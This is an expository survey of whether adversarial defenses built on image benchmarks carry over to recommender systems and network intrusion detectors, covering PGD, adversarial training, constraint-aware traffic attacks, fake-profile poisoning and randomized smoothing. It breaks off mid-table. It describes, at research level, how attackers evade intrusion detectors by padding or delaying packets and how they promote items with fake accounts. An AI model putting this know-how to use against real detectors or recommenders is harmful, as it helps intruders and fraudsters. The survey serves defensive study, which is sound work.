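# Adversarial Defenses from Image Benchmarks in Recommender Systems and Network Intrusion Detection

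## How defenses are built and scored on image benchmarks, and what the two applications do

An adversarial defense is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Researchers built most of these defenses for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and they compare them on a few public image datasets. But attackers can also gain money or access by fooling recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts a person sees, and network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), which watch network traffic for signs of attack. The evidence is mixed on whether defenses that do well on images also do well in these two applications.

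### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change is usually too faint to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a horse still looks like a horse to a person, but the classifier labels it a truck. Researchers usually limit how far the altered image can be from the original. Let x be the original image, written as a list of numbers (one for each pixel and colour), and x′ the altered one. The attacker may choose any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The permitted images form the norm ball around x.

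Two common distances are L2, the straight-line distance, and L∞, the largest change to any single number. The standard L∞ budget for small images is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8 levels, though all of them may change at once.

Using a norm ball assumes that no change inside it alters what the picture shows. This is only roughly true even for pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people viewed images altered within the 8/255 budget, and estimated that about 10% of the images no longer fit their original label. The assumption holds even less well for network traffic and recommendation rankings.

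Searching the whole ball for the most harmful image is hopeless, since a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 numbers to vary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard shortcut. It relies on the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows for each pixel value which direction of change makes things worse. One step of the L∞ version is

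$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

where f is the model, θ its weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The attack pushes every value by α in the harmful direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from where it began or left the valid colour range. After several repetitions the result is an image inside the ball that the model finds hard, though there is no guarantee that it is the hardest one.

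### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns this attack into a source of training data. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the trainer minimizes the resulting loss in the outer problem. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution.

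Each training step in the recipe of Bartoldson and colleagues starts with a batch of labelled images. The program shifts each image to a random point inside its norm ball, then runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current model. The steps add up to 20/255 and the ball is only 16/255 across, so the attack can get from any point in the ball to any other. The program then adjusts the model's weights to lower the TRADES loss, which scores the model on the clean image and adds a penalty when its prediction shifts between the clean image and the altered one. The weight on that penalty sets how much clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, the trainer will give up for robustness. The program then draws the next batch and attacks the updated model.

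Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The basic procedure has been stable for years. In February 2026 Huang, Chen and Lin, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, and the same TRADES loss, for their small-image experiments. Much of the recent gain has come from data. Researchers now train on millions of synthetic images from diffusion models, which are image generators, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them for their best model.

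Bartoldson and colleagues predict, from trends across model size, dataset size and image quality, that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even as all three increase. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs altered by a stated attack. They estimate that humans also score near 90% on such images, because some altered images no longer match their original labels.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

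If an attack fails to fool a model, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a useless defense look effective.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein showed how often this had happened in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that tune their own step size, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested published defenses with AutoAttack, and in all but one case robust accuracy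 was lower than originally reported. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 of 49 cases, and more than 30 points lower in 8.

AutoAttack is now the default test for RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defenses that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimization loop while classifying. They argue that other defenses often just make gradient-based attacks harder to run, without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defense, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. According to Huang and colleagues, the models competing on the leaderboard all rely on adversarial training.

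The main dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The table gives selected results from the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training as of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
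| WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training and 20 million synthetic images, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Highest clean accuracy: a robust and an ordinary network combined, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| Highest robust accuracy: WideResNet-94-16 with 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the best model, at half the budget (4/255). When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024.

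Even AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some models. A model using MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside an already robust network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. An adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The ImageNet record above is also a MeanSparse model's score under AutoAttack, so it may be a little high.

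Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones and found that papers on robust models rarely report the undefended baseline, so they often omit how much clean accuracy the defense loses. Where an undefended model of exactly the same architecture had a published score, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The best recent recipes lose less than that average. For example, the two WideResNet-28-10 rows in the table differ by only 2.3 points.

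Robust accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model handles kinds of change that the attack did not include. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog and no attacker. The undefended model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but it shows that a model can gain robustness to one kind of change and lose it to another, even on small pictures.

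### How a recommender ranks items, and who attacks it

A recommender starts from a record of which users chose, bought or rated which items. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, describe its task as using that record to learn a function that predicts a user's response to an item. In collaborative filtering, the model uses only the pattern of choices, such as who watched a film, and has no information about the film's content.

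The common design gives each user and each item an embedding, a short list of numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i$$

For a user with embedding (0.9, 0.1), an item at (1.0, 0.2) scores 0.92 and an item at (0.1, 1.0) scores 0.19, so the system ranks the first item higher. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of entries, and training determines all of them.

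What matters to a recommender is the order of the items, so a popular way to train one is with a pairwise ranking loss. The best-known is Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR). For a user u, the training program picks an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, and computes

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(u,i) - s(u,j)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen item is the one that scored 0.92 and the other scored 0.19, the loss is about 0.39. With the scores the other way round it would be about 1.12, and training would move the embeddings to correct the order. After many such comparisons, users with similar histories end up with similar embeddings.

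Recommender systems are vulnerable because anyone who can open an account can add to the record of user choices that shapes what everyone else sees. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists personal gain, commercial rivalry, disruption and the steering of public opinion among the motives for attack. Some attackers want to raise the ranking of an item, typically their own product, and others want to lower the ranking of a competitor's item. Less commonly, attackers want to make recommendations worse for everybody. They usually create a batch of fake user profiles whose recorded choices count for or against the target item.

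Fake profiles are a poisoning attack: they plant false data in what the model learns from. Everything described so far for images concerns evasion attacks, which alter an input to a model that has already finished training. Zhang and colleagues explain why research on recommenders leans so heavily towards poisoning. A collaborative filtering model cannot handle a new user or item until someone updates it, so it offers no natural opening for an altered input at the moment of use. Their definition of robustness follows from this. With D⁺ as the training data, D⁻ as the test data and f(D⁻) as the model's performance on the test data, a recommender is robust if

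$$|f_{D^+}(D^-) - f_{D^+ + \Delta}(D^-)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } \|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The budget ε now limits Δ, the change to the training data, and τ is the largest change in performance that the operator will accept. Checking one candidate attack against this definition requires retraining the model on the altered data, whereas an evaluator on an image benchmark only has to run a trained model on an altered image.

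Evasion is possible when the recommender uses more than the record of users' choices. Zhang and colleagues classify changes to an item's side information, such as its description, as a separate type of attack. Visual recommenders most closely resemble the image benchmarks because they also use features that an image model extracts from product photos, which sellers control.

### How an intrusion detector reaches a verdict, and who attacks it

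A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) points out that a NIDS needs access only to the traffic, so operators do not have to install it on every device. Older systems compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, which produces few false alarms but misses new attacks. Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, which catches some new attacks but raises more false alarms. Machine learning can be used to build anomaly detectors, and also to train classifiers on labelled examples of harmless and malicious traffic.

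In most machine-learning intrusion detection systems, the model's input is a summary of each connection rather than raw packets. A program first groups packets into flows, one for each connection, using the addresses and ports at the two ends and the protocol. When a connection closes or goes quiet, the program summarizes it as a row of statistics, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the average packet size, and the typical gap between packets. The model turns that row into a score, and the system raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

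The threshold matters a lot because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one flow in 10,000 is malicious and the detector flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each malicious flow. A defense that lowers clean accuracy by two points looks worthwhile on CIFAR-10, but it could make a NIDS useless if the added errors fall on harmless flows.

In network intrusion detection, an intruder, or malicious software acting for one, tries to get harmful traffic classified as harmless. The direct route is evasion, changing the traffic until its statistics look ordinary while the attack still works. Ennaji and colleagues call evasion a fundamental threat to NIDS because attackers have considerable freedom in how they shape their own traffic. Attackers can also use poisoning, especially where a detector keeps learning what is normal from the live network. Because evasion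 is the direct route, the timing of attacks in intrusion detection is closer to the image setting than it is in collaborative filtering. The input, however, is a row of interdependent statistics, which is much less like a benchmark image than a product photo is.

### What can carry over

"Using an image defense" in one of these systems can refer to quite different methods, and a result about one method is weak evidence about the others.

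The most direct way to transfer a defense is to reuse a trained robust model. Croce and colleagues offer a collection of such models that can be loaded with a line of code, and the developer of a visual recommender could use one, with its weights unchanged, to extract features from product photos. However, the model was trained to keep its class labels stable under attack, while the recommender uses its features to rank items. A NIDS that works on flow statistics can't use such a model because its inputs aren't images.

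A training recipe is easier to transfer to other domains because the min-max problem makes sense for any model with a loss and a gradient. A developer can keep the procedure and change what the inner attack is allowed to alter, which in a NIDS would be the flow statistics. Collaborative filtering has no pixels to perturb, so a common substitute is to perturb the embeddings during training. However, the main threat to recommenders is fake users, and experiments would have to show whether resistance to small embedding shifts also brings resistance to them. The recipe's supporting parts may not transfer either. Much of its recent progress on images has relied on millions of convincing synthetic pictures, and a developer in another domain would need something equivalent.

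Researchers can also borrow the method of scoring robustness without the defenses. They set a budget ε for how much an input may change, run several attacks, count the worst result, and report clean and robust accuracy side by side. Testing against strong attacks is useful in any domain. The budget is less suited to network intrusion detection, because a score covering all changes within ε counts alterations that no real traffic could produce.

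### What would show that a defense degrades

Showing that a defense degrades outside the image setting requires measuring the same defense in both settings, with an undefended baseline for each measurement and attacks of comparable strength.

The baseline matters because raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. Robust accuracy of 67% on ten classes of pictures is not equivalent to 67% on two classes of traffic, if only because guessing gets 10% in the first case and 50% in the second when classes are of equal size. Studies of recommenders often do not report accuracy at all. A typical measure is the hit ratio, which under attack may record how often the target item appears in users' top recommendations. One way to compare defenses across tasks is to calculate the share of the attack's damage that each removes. In the table, the attack lowers the accuracy of the undefended WideResNet-28-10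 by 94.78 points and that of the defended one by 25.13, so the defense removes about 73% of the damage, while lowering clean accuracy by 2.3 points. A study of a NIDS or a recommender could likewise report the share of damage removed and the loss in clean performance, using its own performance measure.

A defense's score would have to include both its accuracy on unaltered pictures and the share of attack damage it removes. A small network near the bottom of the RobustBench list, which comes with a proof of robustness, has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, a loss of about 12 points under attack. That loss is 87% smaller than the undefended model's, a larger reduction than the WideResNet achieves, but the small network gets most unaltered pictures wrong.

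Comparable attack strength is the hardest of the three to arrange. A budget of 8/255 per colour value has no natural equivalent in packets or purchases. An evaluator could choose the budget that does equal harm to the undefended model in each setting, or start from what a real attacker could afford. These choices can give different answers, so researchers should report which they made. The effort behind the attack also has to match. In a demonstration on just 50 pictures, Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 58% for one model with plain PGD and 52% with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. If a defense faces AutoAttack on images but only a quick one-step attack on traffic, it can seem to work better on traffic than it does. A defense can also misleadingly seem to fail, for instance because nobody retuned the budget or the training settings for the new data.

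Few studies do all of this. Ennaji and colleagues complain that NIDS studies use different datasets, metrics and settings, which makes them hard to compare even with each other. More often, a study compares a defended model with an undefended one within a single application. This can show whether the defense helps there, which is probably more useful for an operator to know. Showing that the defense is less effective there than on images also requires testing it on images against an attack of similar strength.

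## Which assumptions of the image setting fail for traffic and rankings

The norm ball is a reasonable approximation of what an attacker can do to an image, because an attacker can set each colour value separately, every image in the ball could exist as a file, and a small distance usually means that a person won't notice the change. Network traffic generally meets none of these conditions. Product photos meet them, but a small change to a photo can alter a ranking without changing the photo's class label. Fake users are a different kind of problem because they harm the recommender during training.

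### From packets to features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal account of the difference. Their own experiments concern Android malware, but the definitions apply to any domain. The problem space Z contains real objects, such as pictures, apps or sequences of packets. The feature space X contains the rows of n numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping connects the two:

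$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$$

For an image, φ does almost nothing, because the pixel values in the file are already the classifier's input. In a flow-based NIDS, φ is the program that computes a connection's statistics from its packets.

An attacker who has worked out a harmful row of features still has to find packets that produce it, and φ usually can't be inverted to get them. Ten packets of 600 bytes have the same count, total and mean as five packets of 200 bytes and five of 1,000, so the row does not determine the traffic. Other rows match no traffic at all. φ is also usually not differentiable, because it counts whole packets and cuts the stream into connections at time limits, and these steps have no useful gradient. PGD can show that a larger mean packet size would lower the detector's score, but not which packets to send.

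Where φ is differentiable, an attacker doesn't need an inverse and can follow the gradient back to the object itself. This is possible in visual recommenders because every step from pixels to features has a gradient, even though the image model discards information about the photo. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, note that some traffic models read the sequence of packet lengths, directions and time gaps directly. These models don't use summary statistics, but the packets must still obey the protocol. For instance, a TCP acknowledgement can't come before the packet it acknowledges.

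### The feasible set

The feasible set contains the rows that could come from real objects. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, define it by a list of rules Ω:

$$\mathcal{X}_\Omega = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : x \text{ satisfies every rule in } \Omega\}$$

Altered network traffic has to obey several kinds of rules, whereas an altered image would have to obey little more than the valid range of colour values. Some rules fix the features that an attacker can't influence. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) worked with 82 flow statistics and let the attacker alter 42 of them, mostly the size and timing of packets sent from the attacker's own machine. The statistics of the server's replies, the TCP flags and the protocol fields stayed fixed. Other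 rules set data types, so a packet count must be a whole number and a yes/no field must be 0 or 1. The rest are relations between features; for example, total bytes must equal the packet count times the mean packet size. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) identified 324 fixed features and 360 relations, 34 of them non-linear, for a version of CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic.

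Some features fall between fixed and free. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) has a middle category for statistics that an attacker can influence only by repeating some behaviour across many flows. It also acknowledges that a row can pass its rules without matching any packet trace that editing could produce.

Pierazzi and colleagues close this gap by placing the constraints on the object. Let T be a sequence of changes that turns the object z into T(z). They ask four things of it, which for traffic would look roughly like this:

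- The attacker must be able to make the changes. Malware on one machine can add, pad or delay its own packets, but it can't rewrite the server's answers.
- The object must keep its meaning, so the malicious traffic still has to do its harm.
- It must look plausible to an analyst who inspects it.
- It must survive preprocessing, such as a firewall that drops malformed packets before the detector sees them.

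With Γ for these four constraints and f for a function that falls as the model moves towards the attacker's preferred answer, the attack becomes

$$\min_{T} \; f(\varphi(T(z))) \quad \text{subject to } T(z) \text{ satisfying } \Gamma$$

The attacker now chooses T instead of a feature shift δ, and the features change by δ plus what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, adding a packet to raise the byte total also changes the packet count, the mean and the time gaps. These side effects don't follow a gradient, so they may help or hinder the attacker.

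Two theorems connect the spaces. The first is that a real attack exists only if a harmful row exists under the rules Ω. A defender who could rule out every such row would therefore rule out real attacks too, which is part of the appeal of robustness proofs. The theorem gives no protection if Ω is an arbitrary small ball and real attackers can step outside it. The second is that a harmful row guarantees a real attack if the attacker also knows changes that can reach any row the rules permit. This condition holds for images, where the attacker can set any pixel to any value, but it is generally false for traffic.

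Pierazzi and colleagues show what this mistake can lead to. They attacked an Android malware detector and a hardened version of it, designed so that an attacker must change more features to evade it. Their attack transplants working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Evading the hardened version did take more feature changes, but for both detectors the attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app in the test, except those on which the transplanting software crashed. Most transplants took less than 100 seconds. The extra feature changes took the attacker little effort, so the earlier evaluation, which had measured effort by the size of those changes, overestimated the defense.

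### A flow worked through

A network flow with 10 packets and 6,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 600 bytes. The developer puts these statistics on a common scale before giving them to a model, here by dividing the packet count by 5, the bytes by 2,000 and the mean by 200. If the defender trains against an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, each scaled feature may change by at most 0.1.

| Flow | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Scaled shifts |
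|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | none |
| Only the mean raised | 10 | 6,000 | 620 | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| One 1,000-byte packet added | 11 | 7,000 | 636 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.18 |

The second row is inside the ball but can't exist, because 6,000 bytes in 10 packets always average 600 bytes per packet. The third row takes almost no effort to produce, yet it is outside the ball on all three features.

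In raw units, the ball allows changes of up to half a packet, 200 bytes in the total and 20 bytes in the mean. Packets are whole, so the count has to stay at 10 and the mean has to be a tenth of the total. The only possible flows in the ball have 10 packets and between 5,800 and 6,200 bytes, and they form a line through a three-dimensional box. PGD tends to push every feature to the edge of its range, which leads to a corner of the box, where the packet count is either 9.5 or 10.5. Much of the adversarial training with this ball would therefore use traffic that nobody can send, and none of it would include a flow with one more packet. Widening the ball to 0.5 would include that flow, but also impossible ones, such as 12 packets that total 5,000 bytes and average 700.

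Jin and Apostolaki make the same complaint about an existing robustness guarantee for traffic classifiers. The guarantee covers a region of feature space, and they say that injecting a single dummy packet can easily move a flow out of that region.

The shape of the ball also depends on the scaling, which the developer chooses for other reasons. On images, a budget of 8/255 allows the same change to every colour value. Zaro used a logarithmic scale, on which a budget of 0.2 let the attacker multiply the median feature by about 1.9, with factors from 1.4 to 2.8 across the middle half of the features. At 0.5 the median factor was 5. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, object to such distances more generally, because image attacks keep them small so that people won't notice the change, and nobody looks at a row of flow statistics. They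 instead count how many features the attacker has to alter. This is closer to the attacker's real difficulty, though it treats easy and hard changes alike.

Even a flow that can be sent may be useless to the attacker. Jin and Apostolaki give the example of delaying an internet call's packets until the traffic looks like web browsing, which fools the classifier but makes the call unusable. Similarly, an attacker who slows a flood of requests to the pace of ordinary visitors evades the detector but no longer floods the target.

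### How many standard adversarial examples break the rules

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks produce impossible inputs. They trained a small neural network on NSL-KDD, an old, widely used intrusion dataset, ran seven standard attacks on the dataset's malicious records, and filtered the results. The filter rounds yes/no fields to 0 or 1, then keeps a record only if it has exactly one protocol and the protocol allows its service and connection flag. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid, depending on the attack. PGD and two related methods suited the task badly because they alter every feature at once. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for very small changes, produced the fewest invalid examples.

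The filter as printed covers TCP traffic and checks categories and yes/no fields. It would not catch an arithmetic error like the 620-byte mean, so the true share of impossible records may be higher. Zaro checked arithmetic on a corrected version of a newer dataset, CIC-IDS2017, using eight relations, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered flow satisfied all eight. After the attacks, a relation failed on average in 74% to 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and budget. At the smallest budget, 0.05, the range was 74% to 81%.

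Researchers know about the problem but often don't correct it. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that some flow features are exact functions of others, so a change that ignores these dependencies produces a record that no real flow could produce. All five attacks in that study ignore them.

### Do the rules protect the detector?

If most adversarial examples are impossible, perhaps the ball simply exaggerates the danger. Inside the ball it can only exaggerate. With B for the ball and L for the detector's loss,

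$$\max_{x' \in B \,\cap\, \mathcal{X}_\Omega} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} L(x')$$

because an attacker who must obey the rules has fewer options. A detector that resists everything in B also resists every possible flow in B, and robust accuracy measured over the whole of B is too pessimistic about those flows. (The inequality has nothing to offer on the extra 1,000-byte packet, which is outside B.)

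Grini and colleagues found that removing the invalid examples reduced severity, their measure of an attack's damage, by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. They also tried the examples on seven other models, where severity fell in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and attack. For PGD against a convolutional network, it fell from 54.38 to 0.16. The exception was a nearest-neighbour classifier under JSMA, an attack that alters only a few features, where severity rose from 35.39 to 44.13. JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack also kept most of their severity against two of the other simple models.

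This shows that attacks which ignore the rules mostly fail once someone enforces them, but it doesn't show how well an attacker would do by following the rules from the start. Zaro's experiment comes closer to testing that. Instead of discarding inconsistent flows, the program repaired them by recalculating the dependent features after every step of the attack. At the largest budget, a convolutional network detected 18.7% of attack flows without the repair and 20.7% with it, while a transformer detected 66.7% without it and 65.6% with it. None of the four models tested showed a significant difference. So although most of the adversarial flows had been inconsistent, there were similar, consistent flows that evaded detection about as often. The repair enforces only eight relations, so some repaired flows may still be impossible.

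Simonetto and colleagues found the sharpest contrast, using a neural network trained on the CTU-13 botnet data. Plain PGD fooled the network on 100% of the botnet examples, but none of the results were valid. When they used a mathematical solver to move the PGD results to the nearest valid row, every row became valid and none fooled the network any longer. A different search, which started from copies of the original flow and optimized for misclassification, small distance and validity together, found a valid and successful example in 100% of cases. An evaluator who stopped at the solver's results would therefore have wrongly called the network safe. The same search succeeded on only 5.41% of examples against a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Ignoring the validity rules would have raised that to just 7.62%, so most of the resistance came from the forest.

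Sheatsley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on NSL-KDD, the dataset that Grini and colleagues used. Their attacks obeyed rules learned from the data, such as which services go with which protocol. The attacks still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on images do. An attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time.

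On balance, the rules seem to be a weak defense for a neural network when the attacker takes them into account. However, these experiments favor the attacker. All of them work on rows of features without sending packets, and they assume knowledge of the model or unrestricted access to its scores. In practice, an attacker may have to learn by probing, and *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that frequent probing can set off alerts.

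### A ranking can change while the label stays the same

Impossible inputs matter much less for a visual recommender, since a slightly altered product photo is still a photo. The problem is the definition of success, because an attack can change an item's rank without changing its predicted class. Suppose a user's top three items score 2.00, 1.98 and 1.95, and the seller of the third alters its photo just enough to gain 0.06. The item now scores 2.01 and ranks first. An image classifier may still label the photo a running shoe, and a robustness benchmark would count the unchanged label as a success for the defense.

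If the altered photo moves the item's embedding from q to q + Δq, the inner-product score for a user with embedding p changes by p · Δq, which is at most ‖p‖ ‖Δq‖. To guarantee that the third item stays out of first place, a defense must hold this change to 0.05 or less, the gap between 2.00 and 1.95. For a user embedding of length 1.5, the item's embedding may move by no more than about 0.033. A stable class label doesn't guarantee this, because a class can cover a large region and the features can move anywhere within it without changing the label. Adversarial training may well make the features steadier in practice, but robust accuracy doesn't measure how much steadier.

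Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, distinguished pointwise from pairwise robustness for web search, where authors edit pages to rise in the results. Pointwise robustness, which they adapted from work on classifiers, considers each document alone. Pairwise robustness is the smallest change that lifts one document above another. For a ranker that scores documents by a weighted sum of features, with weights w, this is the score gap divided by ‖w‖. Goren and colleagues argue that regularization, which keeps the weights small, should therefore give steadier rankings. Smaller weights can't be the whole explanation, since halving every weight also halves every gap and leaves the order exactly as easy to change. Still, more strongly regularized rankers did give steadier results in a contest in which 52 students rewrote documents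 over eight rounds to climb the rankings for 31 queries. The students were real competitors for rank, but nobody computed the worst possible edit.

Image defenses carried over unchanged can also fail during training. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) adapted a classification defense directly to a ranking model, and the training loss diverged, possibly because the adversarial examples were too strong. The paper instead trains on examples from an attack that pushes an embedding as far as it can from its original position. This defense directly addresses Δq, the quantity on which the ranking depends.

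The threat is greatest for new items. A long sales record determines much of an established item's position, but *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) describes recommenders that must rank a new item by its content alone because it has no history.

### Fake users change what the model learns

Adversarial training for collaborative filtering perturbs embeddings because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, most of the input features are discrete, such as the identity numbers of users and items, and adding 0.1 to a user's number means nothing. The best-known method, adversarial personalized ranking (APR), looks for embeddings Θ that solve

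$$\min_\Theta \; L(D; \Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(D; \Theta + \Delta)$$

where D is the record of users' choices and λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. D is the same in both terms. The method asks for embeddings that still fit the existing record after a small shift. An attacker with fake accounts replaces D with a larger record, and training then settles on different embeddings, which may be much further away than ε.

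Suppose a deliberately crude recommender places each item at the average position of the users who bought it. An item with 20 genuine buyers sits at (0.1, 1.0), and its dot-product score for a user at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.19. Twenty fake accounts with tastes at (1.0, 0.2) then buy the item. It moves about 0.6, to (0.55, 0.6), and its score for that user almost triples to 0.56. If the item had 20,000 genuine buyers, the same twenty accounts would move it by only about 0.001. The number of fake accounts relative to genuine buyers limits this attacker, and a fixed ε around every embedding does not reflect that. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) partly addresses this by varying the size of the perturbation between users, but it still perturbs embeddings and adds no fake profiles.

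Real recommenders can react more erratically than an average. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh and McAuley, 2022) reports experiments on four datasets in which altering one random interaction of one user in the training data drastically changed the recommendation lists of all users. The experiments measured how much the lists changed, and changing the lists is easier than putting a chosen product at the top of them. Still, the results show that a tiny change to the training data can have a large effect on the model.

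The attacker's aim also differs. The inner maximization in APR searches for the perturbation that most harms recommendations overall, while someone who buys fake accounts typically wants to promote one product and may leave the rest alone. *LoRec* (2024) argues that such varied objectives weaken the protection from adversarial training.

The same mismatch exists within image classification. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) defends image models against poisoned training data. Standard adversarial training, which targets evasion, gave a worse trade-off between protection and performance than a version that creates poisoned examples during training and mixes them into each batch. The min-max approach worked against poisoning once the inner attack resembled the real one. For a recommender, the inner attack would have to simulate fake profiles.

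Embedding perturbations could still help indirectly, if embeddings that tolerate small shifts also move less when fake data arrive. Zhang and colleagues cite PamaCF, a theoretical analysis of how adversarial training can improve both a recommender's robustness and its ordinary performance.

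## What robustness proofs cover for rankings and traffic

A certificate is a proof that a model's output cannot change under any alteration within a stated limit. Unlike a good score against PGD or AutoAttack, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that limit.

### Randomized smoothing

The best-known certificates for large models come from randomized smoothing, which needs only the model's predictions. The method makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and returns the class that the model predicts most often.

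Certification takes two rounds. In the version used by Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, the program first classifies 20 noisy copies to find the leading class. It then classifies 200 fresh copies, counts how many fall in that class, and calculates a lower bound p on the class's true share. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If p is above one half, the smoothed model's answer stays the same for every input within an L2 distance of

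$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise the program abstains.

The formula works because the noisy copies overlap. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of copies moves with it, but much of the new cloud covers the same ground as the old one. The leading class therefore keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

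which falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = R. This is true of any model, however erratic. With more than two classes, an upper bound on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives that version.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. This wouldn't cover the standard benchmark perturbation budget even on small images, where changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 moves a picture by an L2 distance of 1.74.

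### One more packet, or two

The flow from the previous section had 10 packets and 6,000 bytes, with the packet count divided by 5, the bytes by 2,000 and the mean packet size by 200. Suppose a smoothed detector flags it as malicious with R = 0.58, and the attacker adds packets.

| Packets added | L2 distance moved | Inside the radius? |
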